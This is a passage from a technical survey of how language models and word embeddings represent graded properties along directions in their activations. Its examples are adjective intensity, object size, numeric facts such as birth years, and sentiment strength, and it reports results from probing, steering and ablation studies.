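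The pooled accuracy of 0.653 does not establish that the vector orders negative words well, because it could come mostly from positive half-scales. Suppose each word has a polarity and an intensity, so that "good" is (1, 1), "awesome" is (3, 3), "bad" is (−1, 1) and "horrible" is (−3, 3). The vector for "awesome" minus "good" is then (2, 2). Its dot product is 4 with "good" and 12 with "awesome", but 0 with both "bad" and "horrible". This vector would order every positive pair correctly and do no better than chance on the negative ones, for an overall accuracy of about 0.75.

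Averaging over both polarities removes this problem. "Horrible" minus "bad" is (−2, 2), and its average with (2, 2) is (0, 2), which contains only intensity and so orders both positive and negative words. Garí Soler and Apidianaki averaged five pairs, adding "ancient" minus "old", "gorgeous" minus "pretty" and "hideous" minus "ugly" to the two above. The average scored 0.650 on DeMelo, almost the same as "awesome" minus "good" alone. If "awesome" minus "good" had contained a lot of polarity, the average should have scored noticeably higher. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that positive and negative words share an intensity direction in BERT.

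Garí Soler and Apidianaki reported only pooled scores for positive and negative half-scales, though separate scores would settle the matter more directly. They left full scales, which run from "horrible" to "awesome", for future work.

### Intensity or rarity?

Stronger words tend to be rarer among both positive and negative words. "Awesome" is rarer than "good", and "horrible" is rarer than "bad", so a direction that represented rarity would also pass the polarity test. But ranking by the vector gets 56 of 61 pairs right on Wilkinson, while ranking by word frequency gets only 46 right. The vector therefore very likely reflects more than frequency, at least on that dataset.

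It is unclear how much the vector captures beyond word frequency and number of senses. Garí Soler and Apidianaki compared the vector's score with those of frequency and number of senses, but didn't combine the two or remove their effects from the vector. A direction that mixed rarity, number of senses and, say, formality might score higher than any one of them without representing intensity.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, the clinical study mentioned earlier, shows how much such a control can matter. A classifier given only the words in each medical claim recovered the grade of evidence better than the activations did, and adding the activations to the classifier did not improve it in any of the 22 models. After the experimenters removed what the words alone predicted, the activations' rank correlation with the true grade was only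 0.114 and was not significant in any model. Medical claims contain far more words than a single adjective, so the result may not carry over to adjectives, but the same kind of analysis would suit them.

### Answering indirect questions

Garí Soler and Apidianaki also used the vector to interpret indirect answers. For example, the answer "It was a great ad" to the question "Was it a good ad?" implies yes. They predicted yes if the adjective in the answer was at least as intense as the one in the question, and no otherwise. They reversed the prediction if the answer contained a negation.

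On 123 such exchanges, the best version of the vector was right 91 times. Always guessing yes would have been right 85 times, and three of the twelve versions tested did worse than that. The vector looks better on macro F1, which gives equal weight to the yes and no cases. The best version scored 0.725, compared with 0.409 for always guessing yes, 0.551 for frequency and at most 0.641 for word2vec.

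This is a slightly odd test of intensity. If the reply had been "It was a horrible ad", a perfect intensity direction would give the wrong answer, since "horrible" is more intense than "good". The test also doesn't show whether BERT uses the vector. The experimenters computed the cosines from BERT's activations and applied the rule themselves, and they never changed an activation to see whether BERT's predictions changed.

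### Other languages and other adjectives

The method carried over only partly to other languages. In *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) had the DeMelo and Wilkinson scales translated into French, Spanish and Greek, and built intensity vectors from a BERT-style model for each language. On DeMelo, the best vectors scored 0.670 in Spanish, against 0.585 for frequency. They were slightly ahead of frequency in French (0.610 against 0.602) and slightly behind it in Greek (0.589 against 0.596). The French data contain even more ties than the English, which may explain part of the drop. On the translated Wilkinson scales, the vectors scored higher than frequency in all three languages.

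Garí Soler and Apidianaki also tested whether the English intensity vector could distinguish scalar adjectives from relational ones such as "wooden" and "chemical", which do not come in degrees. They expected relational adjectives to be roughly perpendicular to the vector, and scalar adjectives to point towards it or away from it. A classifier using the size of the cosine was right 54.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A classifier using only word frequency was right 66.9 percent of the time. BERT did encode the distinction, since a classifier using the whole activation reached 94.6 percent.

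This counts against their earlier description of the vector as a "pure and general representation of intensity", but it weakens the claim about order less. Subtracting one word's representation from another's cancels anything the two have in common, so the intensity vector carries no information about where zero intensity should lie. All the adjectives could sit well to one side of zero and still be in the right order.

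### Activations in later models

Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) compared eight models, including GPT-4, in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*. They examined activations in only four of them, the base and large versions of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. For the other four, they used the models' answers or the probabilities the models gave to phrases.

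Their main change to the intensity vector was to put all the words of a half-scale into one input, such as "good great wonderful awesome". They shuffled the words ten times and averaged each word's activations, so that its rank could not be inferred from its place in the list. The accuracy of RoBERTa's base version rose from 0.645 to 0.748 on Crowd and from 0.820 to 0.934 on Wilkinson. With separate sentences, it had done worse on both than fastText, another method with one fixed vector per word (0.685 and 0.836). BERT's base version fell from 0.735 to 0.706 on Crowd but reached 0.967 (59 of 61 pairs) on Wilkinson.

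Lin and colleagues suggested that the improvement occurs because models, like people, distinguish words more sharply when the words appear side by side. If so, the activation for "good" might reflect how the word compares with its neighbors in the list, rather than just a stored degree of goodness. A direction that orders words in a list is still evidence of ordinal structure, but it is weaker evidence that each word has a fixed place on a scale.

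Lin and colleagues also tested whether a word's scale can be identified from its activations. They represented each scale by the sum of the vectors for its weakest and strongest words, then ranked all the scales by their cosine similarity to a given adjective's vector. Their score was the average of 1/rank for the correct scale, so 1 is perfect. BERT-large scored 0.805 on Crowd. But for any word at the end of a scale, the sum includes that word's own vector, which makes the task easier. When they averaged the similarities to a scale's members and left out the word being tested, the score fell to 0.481. Tests that rank words within a scale avoid this difficulty because the experimenter already knows which words belong together.

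More recently, Singh examined Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations for size adjectives and found the small words at one extreme and "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other. The other recent adjective studies described below use only model outputs, either answers or probabilities.

### Evidence from answers

A model's answers can show that it distinguishes "warm" from "hot", but not whether it represents the difference as a direction. Lin and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge by comparing phrases such as "good but not awesome" and "awesome but not good". A model was correct if it assigned the first phrase a higher probability. They used three datasets, DeMelo, Crowd and Wilkinson, and for each one chose whichever of 34 templates worked best on the other two, which guards against picking a template that happens to suit the test. Flan-T5-xl, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, scored 0.648, 0.612 and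 0.754 on the three datasets, respectively. GPT-4, which was asked which phrase was more natural, scored 0.666, 0.739 and 0.852.

BERT-base scored 0.509 on Crowd when tested with these phrases, while the intensity vector from its activations scored 0.706 or more. The model may fail to use information that its activations contain. But a phrase can also be unlikely for reasons unrelated to intensity, so the two scores do not measure the same thing.

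*Adjective Scale Probe* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2023) found a similar gap between what models appear to know and how they answer. On most of its tests of degree meaning, models did worse than always giving the most common answer. After extra training on some of the tests, DeBERTa did well on adjectives and tests left out of that training. Liu, Xiang and Ding took this as a sign that DeBERTa already knew about degrees and only needed to learn how to apply that knowledge.

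*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used Wilkinson's scales to test 36 models on expressions such as "let alone". After "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", a model should predict a statement that the tiny rock is easier to lift. To pass, it had to prefer that statement more strongly than it did when "or" replaced "let alone". Several fairly small models passed, but no model trained on about as much text as a person encounters did. Because the control subtracts what the model had already learned about tiny and huge rocks, a high score is evidence that the model understands "let alone" but little evidence of how it stores the adjectives.

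Other studies concern scalar inferences, in which a listener takes a weaker word to rule out a stronger one. People who hear "it is likely" often conclude that it is not certain, but they seldom conclude from "good" that something is not excellent. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 was poor at predicting which inferences people draw. It answered "no" in at least 90 percent of cases, and the much smaller Flan-T5 models did better. A model can therefore rank the words correctly and still misjudge what a speaker implies by choosing the weaker one.

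The method of measurement can also change the result. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 60 pairs of weak and strong words on Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models, both by comparing sentence probabilities and by asking the models directly. The two measures were only weakly correlated, mostly between about 0.10 and 0.25. For Qwen2, the same inferences were very rare when measured by probability but in some cases almost universal when measured by direct questions.

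A model's answers can also depart from the order of the words for practical reasons. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Claude Haiku chose numbers that set the allocation of a resource. When the allocation was already close to its limit, weak words still produced small changes, most strong words produced none, and "drastically" pushed the allocation to the limit. A scale reconstructed from those numbers would place several strong words below "slightly", even though the model may have understood the words and judged a large change to be impossible.

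## Size and other measurable properties of things

Unlike the adjectives in the previous section, nouns such as "mouse" and "whale" do not name degrees, but anyone who reads enough ordinary text can learn that whales are much bigger than mice. To test whether a model represents such knowledge along a line, researchers can build the line from adjectives and then check where the nouns fall on it. The nouns are not used to choose the line, so if they fall in the correct order, the order cannot come from fitting the line to them. Many properties of things also have standard units, such as years or meters, which adjectives lack.

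### Placing nouns on a line from small to big

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, introduced this approach as a preprint. They published the finished study as *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022). They worked mainly with GloVe, a method that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. GloVe vectors are not activations of a language model, but the geometry is the same. The line for size is the difference between the vectors for two antonyms, and a noun's position on it is

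position = x_noun · (x_big − x_small) / ‖x_big − x_small‖.

Suppose the vector for "small" is (0, 0, 5) and the vector for "big" is (3, 4, 5). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the unit direction from "small" to "big" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The table gives the positions of four animals along this direction, and their vectors are also invented. The last column gives their positions along the vector for "big" alone.

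| Animal | Vector | Position from small to big | Position along "big" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 1, 4) | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| dog | (2, 2, 6) | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| horse | (3, 3, 5) | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| whale | (5, 5, 0) | 7.0 | 4.9 |

The line from small to big ranks all four correctly, but "big" alone puts the whale below the dog. In this example, the third number stands for how often a word is used in everyday talk. "Small" and "big" are equally common, so subtracting one from the other cancels that number. Grand and colleagues found a similar effect with real vectors, where using only one end of each scale lowered the median correlation with people's ratings from 0.47 to 0.06.

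They used three words at each end, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", to depend less on any one pair of antonyms. They then averaged the nine possible differences. This average equals the mean of the three big words minus the mean of the three small ones, so it is a difference of class means.

The nine lines for a feature agreed only loosely. Grand and colleagues reported in the preprint that the cosine between one line and the average of the other eight was 0.533, an angle of 57 degrees. Some of that agreement arises because each line shares a word with four of the others. Lines built from six unrelated random vectors, three at each end, would give a cosine of about 0.43. Lines for different features had a cosine of only 0.095, so the antonyms pick out something specific to each feature, but a line's direction depends a lot on which words are chosen.

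### How well the positions match people's ratings

The study covered nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, cities, US states and first names. It tested 17 features, including size, speed, danger, wealth and religiosity. Not every feature suits every category, so Grand and colleagues chose 56 pairings, such as animals by size. For each pairing, 25 people rated the items, usually 50 of them, by moving a slider between the same words that defined the line. Grand and colleagues then dropped four pairings because people's ratings were too inconsistent.

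Across the 52 remaining pairings, the median Pearson correlation between position and average rating was 0.47. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The median pairwise accuracy was 65 percent. Both scores were statistically significant in 32 pairings. The ratings of one half of the participants predicted those of the other half much better than the positions did, with a median correlation of 0.94 and a pairwise accuracy of 88 percent.

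First names by gender had the highest scores, with a correlation of 0.94 and a pairwise accuracy of 87 percent. This is weaker evidence of order than it looks, because the list had 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 unisex ones. If people's ratings follow that grouping, placing the three groups in the right order along a line, with the names in random order within each group, would still get about 83 percent of pairs right.

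The correlation was slightly negative for two pairings, cities by cost (−0.15, with a pairwise accuracy of 47 percent) and professions by indoor or outdoor work (−0.12, with 45 percent). Inconsistent ratings explain little of the variation between pairings, since pairwise accuracy had a correlation of only 0.17 with the consistency of people's ratings. Grand and colleagues suggest that a property may be harder to recover if people describe it in many different words or seldom write about it. That explanation does not easily fit the cost of cities, which people write about constantly. Perhaps advertisements for cheap flights and hotels put "cheap" next to the names of expensive places, though this is a guess.

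The results also depended on the combination of feature and category. Danger and gender worked in every category that Grand and colleagues paired them with. Size worked for animals and mythological creatures, while intelligence worked for only some categories. The line for size is the same for every category, so the antonyms alone cannot explain why it worked in one category and failed in another.

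A few extreme items could produce a high correlation by themselves. For example, a line might place whales and mice correctly but scatter everything in between. To check for this, Grand and colleagues took the 32 significant pairings and removed the most extreme items, two at a time, until ten were gone. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47 and pairwise accuracy from 73 to 66 percent. People's ratings also became a little less consistent, which would account for some of the drop. The remaining items were still ordered better than chance, which is evidence that the lines order the items in the middle as well as separating the extremes.

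### Adjusting the line with human ratings

People's ratings might improve a line that antonyms define poorly. Erk and Apidianaki (2024) tried this on the same ratings in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, using GloVe, BERT and RoBERTa. For BERT and RoBERTa, they averaged each word's activations from the top four layers over several sentences.

Their method looks for a vector f that satisfies two demands at once. Positions along f should match the ratings, and f should point in roughly the same direction as the antonym line d. It minimizes

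α Σ(xᵢ·f − c·yᵢ − b)² + (1 − α)(1 − cos(f, d)),

where yᵢ is the rating of word i, the method learns c and b along with f, and α sets the balance between the two demands. Erk and Apidianaki also added the antonyms themselves to the rated words, with invented ratings just beyond the highest and lowest real ones. They tested each line on words whose ratings it had not seen. The table gives the resulting pairwise accuracy, averaged over pairings of category and feature.

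| Line built from | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Ratings only | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Antonyms and ratings | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Ranking the words by frequency scored 0.58, so RoBERTa's antonym line was no better than frequency. BERT's was no better than GloVe's.

The ratings-only line overfitted, as expected with at most 50 words per category and at least 300 dimensions. It matched the ratings perfectly when Erk and Apidianaki trained it on all of them, even when they first shuffled the ratings among the words. On unseen words, it performed close to chance.

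Combining antonyms and ratings helped most where antonyms alone worked worst. Accuracy rose by an average of 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of pairings with the worst antonym lines, compared with 1.7 points in the fifth with the best. It rose from 0.46 to 0.83 for states by cost and from 0.48 to 0.79 for animals by intelligence, but stayed at 0.87 for first names by gender. The antonym lines for two properties of style, formality and complexity, already worked well in GloVe (0.73 and 0.74), and adding ratings slightly lowered both scores.

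The 0.80 probably overstates how well the combined line would order two new words. Erk and Apidianaki compared each test word with the other test words and with the training words. With 50 words split into 40 for training and 10 for testing, about 90 percent of those comparisons involve a training word, which the method has already learned to place correctly. The ratings-only line had the same advantage and still did badly, so the advantage can't explain the whole improvement.

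Erk and Apidianaki also printed two full rankings of held-out words, which allow a test without this help. One of them orders 13 animals by size:

| Order by | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| People's ratings | bee, ant, butterfly, goldfish, hamster, chipmunk, bird, crow, dog, monkey, seal, mammoth, whale |
| Antonym line | chipmunk, hamster, monkey, butterfly, goldfish, dog, bee, bird, seal, crow, ant, whale, mammoth |
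| Antonyms and ratings | butterfly, bee, chipmunk, bird, hamster, ant, crow, goldfish, seal, dog, monkey, whale, mammoth |

The antonym line orders 49 of the 78 pairs correctly, and the combined line orders 64 correctly. Both lines place the mammoth and the whale at the top, but they put the mammoth above the whale, possibly because "mammoth" is also an adjective for something enormous. The antonym line orders the other animals poorly, with the ant above the seal. People's ratings are also imperfect, since they put the bee below the ant.

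The other ranking orders 21 items of clothing by the wealth they suggest. Here the adjustment reduced the number of correctly ordered pairs from 166 of 210 with the antonym line to 153 with the combined line. The combined line moved tights from 16th place to 4th, close to the 6th place people gave them, but it also moved the sweatshirt, which people rated lowest, up to 14th. Two rankings are too few to determine how large the real improvement is, though they suggest that it varies.

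Erk and Apidianaki also checked spacing by measuring the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. The combined line's typical error was 0.7 in GloVe, 2.0 in BERT and 1.9 in RoBERTa. They had rescaled the ratings to have a variance of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. In BERT and RoBERTa, the combined line recovered some of the order but predicted the ratings less accurately than guessing the average would.

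### Years, populations and coordinates in Llama 2

None of these experiments tests whether a model uses the positions, and GloVe can't show such use because it produces no text. Heinzerling and Inui addressed both problems by studying facts that a language model can state, such as the year Karl Popper was born. Earlier attempts to read measurements out of language models had limited success. Heinzerling and Inui cite one from 2021, in which Liétard and colleagues tried to predict GPS coordinates and got better results with larger models.

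Heinzerling and Inui chose six properties from Wikidata: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" They recorded the model's numerical answer and its activation at the last token of the name, 30 percent of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares (PLS) to predict the answer from the activation. A good prediction means that the activation encodes the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

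Heinzerling and Inui used seven partial least squares (PLS) components of Llama 2 13B's activations to predict the stated birth year, with an R² of 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for five of the six properties and 0.43 for the sixth, elevation. The predictions failed when they shuffled the answers or replaced the activations with random ones.

A few dimensions held most of the information. Across models and properties, two to six components generally reached 95 percent of the highest R², and two or three reached 80 percent. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used 50 to 100 principal components in earlier work on places and dates in Llama 2.

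One component was not enough, however. The figures for birth year in four models are:

| Model | Highest R² | Components for the highest R² | Components for 95% of it | Share of it from one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 50–60% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 11 | 6 | 50–60% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 4 | 3 | 60–70% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 70–80% |

In Llama 2 13B, the best single component has an R² of roughly 0.5 for birth year. It captures the trend from earlier to later births, but with a good deal of error for individual people.

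### Changing Karl Popper's birth year

To test whether these directions affect the answer, Heinzerling and Inui steered the model along one PLS direction at a time, using people and places not used for fitting. They scaled the steering strength, or edit weight, to run from −1 to 1. They edited up to four tokens around the end of the name, and made each edit in five neighboring layers to keep later layers from undoing it.

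Without any edit, Llama 2 13B correctly answered that Popper was born in 1902. The next table shows its answers after edits along three of the PLS components, and the last row gives the rank correlation between edit weight and answer.

| Edit weight | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1955 | 1968 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1957 |
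| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Steering along component 5 gives the best order, although component 1 is most strongly related to birth year across people. Component 2 can make Popper younger but not older. Component 6, which is not in the table, had a rank correlation of just 0.39.

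Even for component 5, the spacing is very uneven. The full push forward moves the birth year by 110 years, while the full push back moves it by 22. The answer also stays the same over long stretches and then jumps. Some years, including 1929 and 1955, appeared along more than one component, which suggests that the model tends to give familiar dates.

Edits to the population of Zittau, a small town in Germany, had a larger effect. The unedited answer was 40,000. A weight of 0.1 along the first population direction raised it to 10 million, weights from 0.2 to 0.4 gave 1.3 billion, and weights of 0.5 or more gave 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world. Negative weights lowered it to 25,000 and eventually to 12,000. The rank correlation was still 0.98, because the answer almost never fell as the weight increased.

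Heinzerling and Inui think the jumps may come partly from how the model splits numbers into tokens and partly from how common certain numbers are in its training text, such as 1.3 billion, once the population of China, and 7.5 billion, once that of the Earth. The answer also switched from digits to words such as "million". A smooth change inside the model could still produce a sudden change in the answer, because the answer is made of discrete tokens. The plateaus are therefore poor evidence about spacing inside the model, but they do show that equal steps along the direction don't always add equal numbers of people to the answer.

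### Effects on other properties

Popper and Zittau are single examples, so Heinzerling and Inui repeated the edits on 100 people or places per property and averaged the rank correlations. They also added three properties (area, founding year and the year a person's career began) and measured side effects for every combination of properties.

The table below summarizes their results for Llama 2 13B. Each row is for one question the model was asked about a property. The first number is the rank correlation for edits along that property's direction, and the rest are for edits along the directions of the other eight properties.

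| Property asked about | Own direction | Average of the other eight | Highest of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of career | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.84 (birth year) |
| Elevation | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.70 (area) |
| Birth year | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.77 (start of career) |
| Death year | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.74 (start of career) |
| Latitude | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.69 (population) |
| Founding year | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 (population) |
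| Population | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.63 (death year) |
| Longitude | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 (area) |
| Area | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 (longitude) |

Edits along one property's direction have large side effects on other properties. Some make sense, such as those among birth year, death year and start of career. Latitude and population are also related, because more people live in the northern hemisphere. But edits along the elevation direction changed stated birth years with a rank correlation of 0.62, although elevation and birth year have no such connection. All 72 side effects were positive, so raising one property tended to raise the others.

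Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model has some directions for numbers in general, or for small versus large, and converts them into years, meters or people depending on the question. The longitude results fit this idea. Longitude can't exceed 180 degrees, but edits along its direction produced changes of thousands of degrees, which would be unlikely if the direction represented places from west to east.

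They also argue that the larger model keeps properties more separate. They report an average effect on the intended property of 0.85 in Llama 2 13B, compared with an average side effect of 0.58. For Llama 2 7B, the figures are 0.65 and 0.53. However, the nine individual values they print for the 13B model average only 0.74. On those values, the intended effect exceeds the average side effect by about 0.16 in the 13B model and 0.13 in the 7B model. These gaps are too similar to support much of a conclusion.

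There is better evidence for property-specific directions within each model. If every direction just meant "larger number", a property's own direction would be the most effective of the nine for only about one of the nine properties. In the 13B model it was the most effective for six, and it tied for first on founding year. In the 7B model it was the most effective for five. A mixture of general and specific directions would explain both this pattern and the large side effects.

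Elevation had by far the lowest R² of the original six properties, but edits along its direction had the highest rank correlation of the six. Part of the reason may be that a few very high places could greatly lower R² without affecting the rank correlation. It is also possible that the elevation direction carries little information about how high particular towns are, but that edits along it still reliably make the model answer with a larger number.

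### Why one direction can work without being the whole store

The edits show that the model's answer responds to a position along a single direction, and usually in the right order. It is tempting to conclude that the model stores the birth year as that position. A simple example shows why this does not follow. Suppose the model computes its answer from positions p₁ and p₂ along two perpendicular directions:

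stated birth year = 1900 + p₁ + p₂.

Suppose Popper has p₁ = 2 and p₂ = 0, which gives a birth year of 1902, and the actress Nina Foch has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 23, which gives 1924. Adding 10 to Popper's p₁ changes his answer to 1912, and adding 20 changes it to 1922, so edits along the first direction have a rank correlation of 1 with the answer. But p₁ wrongly puts Popper later than Foch, because most of the information about Foch's birth year is in p₂.

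The PLS results suggest that a property can be spread over several dimensions. Positions along different PLS components are uncorrelated in the training data, so each component that improves the prediction adds information the earlier ones lacked. Heinzerling and Inui also edited components one at a time, and editing any of several components changed the birth year the model gave for Popper. They acknowledge that one-dimensional edits are probably too simple for such a property, and expect finer control from editing several dimensions together.

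Some of the extra dimensions might encode clues to a person's era, such as a profession or a style of name, which the model combines when it answers. The years might also lie in order along a curve, which takes several straight directions to describe.

It is also unclear how small a space of two to six dimensions is, because the activations have 5,120 components but may vary in far fewer independent ways. Heinzerling and Inui cite estimates of about 10 to 70 for other language models. If the true figure for Llama 2 were 10, finding a property within a ten-dimensional subspace would be uninformative, and finding it within six dimensions would be only mildly informative.

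Their experiments also leave open what one step along a general number direction means. A shift along it that adds 100 years to a birth year might add 100 meters to an elevation, or it might add whatever counts as a comparably large change for elevations. Whether the model uses these positions to make comparisons is also an open question. If it answers "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" by comparing two positions along a direction, it should make mistakes on exactly those pairs whose positions are in the wrong order.

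## Sentiment strength and emotional intensity

Most research on sentiment in language models has studied polarity, or whether a text is positive or negative. It is less clear whether a sentiment direction also represents strength, with "superb" further along it than "good" and "horrible" further in the opposite direction than "bad".

### A direction for positive and negative

In 2023, Tigges and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sentences with the pattern "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". The adjective and verb were either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". They used five methods to compute a direction from the activations at the adjectives. Difference of means, logistic regression and DAS use the positive and negative labels, while PCA and k-means don't. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters, and the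 direction is the line between their centers.

In the model's first layer, PCA and k-means still found directions close to those from the other three methods, with cosines of 0.73 to 0.95. This suggests that these adjectives differ most in polarity at that layer.

To find out what the direction represents in ordinary text, Tigges and colleagues computed the positions of tokens from a large collection of web pages. They divided the range of positions into 20 intervals of equal width, sampled 20 tokens from each, and had GPT-4 label each token in context as positive, neutral or negative. Most tokens at one end were negative, most at the other end were positive, and neutral tokens filled the middle.

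This is evidence of order because the direction was derived from other words, but the order has only three grades. GPT-4 would give "good" and "superb" the same label, so a rising share of positive labels could mean that the words get stronger or just that more of them are positive. Tigges and colleagues also noted that the wide middle was full of neutral words, where they might have expected a gradual fade between positive and negative. They took this as a sign of superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so unrelated words get small values along the direction by accident.

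Even among the most extreme 0.1 percent of tokens at each end, the direction agreed with GPT-4 on only 78 to 89 percent, depending on the method used to find the direction. If position measured strength, these should have been the strongest words in the collection and the easiest to label.

### What patching and ablation tested

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether models use the direction when processing film-review phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which people had rated for sentiment. They reduced the ratings to positive and negative, kept the phrases that the model Pythia-1.4b classified correctly, and made 460 pairs of phrases of equal length. In each pair, they replaced one phrase's position along the direction with the other's at a single layer.

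The table shows how often this reversed the model's answer for the Treebank and for the simple template reviews. The last column gives the average change in the difference between the logits for "Positive" and "Negative". Logits are the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

| Direction from | Template reviews reversed | Treebank phrases reversed | Treebank change in logit difference |
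|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 53.5 percent comes from DAS, which was trained on the template reviews to make this kind of patch succeed. The other four directions reversed only 12 to 17 percent of the Treebank phrases. DAS's result fell to 49.0 percent with two dimensions and 39.4 percent with three. The drop doesn't rule out a second dimension for strength, because the training reviews were all plainly positive or negative.

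The ablation experiment used a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, and Treebank phrases that it had classified correctly. Removing the DAS directions at every token and every layer lowered its accuracy from 100 to 62 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percent. Removing the DAS directions only at commas, where the model seems to collect the sentiment of the preceding phrase, lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half of the total loss.

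These experiments show that the models use something along the direction to decide between positive and negative, but not that they use how far along it a phrase lies. Suppose a model checks only whether the position is above or below zero, with a mild complaint at −1 and a rave review at +3. Swapping the two positions would reverse both answers, and would also do so if the rave were at +1. To test strength, an experimenter could patch the position of a rave review into a mildly positive review and see whether the model predicts stronger praise. The Treebank's original ratings would make such pairs easy to find.

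Steering provides a little evidence about degree. As Tigges and colleagues added larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction to GPT-2 small, its continuations of a positive review became gradually more negative. They showed this for only one prompt, and a gradual change in output could also occur because equally negative words became more likely.

Tigges and colleagues also mention a direction for "valenced words", which are positive or negative rather than neutral. If x is this direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y points towards positive words and x − y towards negative ones. The first section's example of praise and blame used the same arithmetic, and the sum there gave intensity. The valenced-word direction is therefore a natural place to look for intensity, although it could separate valenced words from neutral ones without placing "superb" above "good".

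Later work still focused on polarity. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) probed Llama models and found that sentiment was most concentrated in the middle layers, but this result was for tasks with two answers, positive and negative.

### Star ratings, pain and pleasure

Star ratings grade sentiment more finely than positive and negative labels do. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to predict star ratings for Yelp and Amazon reviews. A recurrent network is an older design that reads a text one word at a time and updates a single state vector with each word. Earlier work had found that networks trained only to tell positive from negative reviews moved this state along a line.

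With three or five possible ratings, the state moved in a plane instead. For five-star Yelp reviews, two dimensions captured more than 98 percent of the variance in the states, and a review's position in the plane almost entirely determined the predicted rating. Aitken and colleagues described the two dimensions as roughly sentiment and intensity. They noticed that "horrible" moved the state differently from several uses of a weaker word such as "poor".

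Five ordered ratings would fit on a line, so their order alone does not explain the second dimension. A second dimension lets the network distinguish several mild words from one strong word, as an example with invented numbers shows. If "poor" moves the state by −1 along a line and "horrible" moves it by −3, a review with three uses of "poor" ends up in the same place as a review with one "horrible", and both must get the same rating. Adding a second number for intensity, −1 for "poor" and +2 for "horrible", puts the first review at (−3, −3) and the second at (−3, 2). The network can then give the first review two stars and the second review one.

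In this example, weak words have to subtract from intensity. If the second number were simply the size of the first, "poor" would be (−1, 1) and "horrible" (−3, 3), and three uses of "poor" would again equal one "horrible". The real networks seem to have worked similarly, since they treated "okay" as evidence for a middling review rather than as no evidence.

Aitken and colleagues checked their interpretation with artificial reviews made from a few words such as "amazing", "good", "okay", "bad" and "awful". Networks trained on these reviews closely resembled those trained on real reviews when the ratings depended on both total sentiment and total intensity, but not when they depended on sentiment alone. This supports the interpretation, though building two totals into the labels was always likely to produce two dimensions. These networks were also trained to predict the ratings. For a language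 model, star ratings are only part of the text it learns to predict, so its training may do less to make it represent intensity.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked for graded pain and pleasure in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. The model had to pick a number from 1 to 3 to earn points, but one choice came with a "momentary feeling" of pain or pleasure. The prompt gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". At the final token, the best ridge probes predicted the numeric intensities with an R² of 0.64 to 0.83. For the eight phrases, the best rank correlations were 0.71 to 0.74 for pain and 0.83 to 0.86 for pleasure.

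Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored each probe on the same prompts, so these figures can't show that the model has an intensity scale. The number was also written in the prompt, so a probe could have detected the digit even if the model didn't represent how bad the pain would be. Training the probes on the numbers and testing them on the phrases would address both problems.

Their steering experiment used the average activation for pleasure minus the average for pain, which is a direction for polarity. Steering along it had almost no effect at small strengths and a modest effect at very large ones.

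### A shared direction within larger differences

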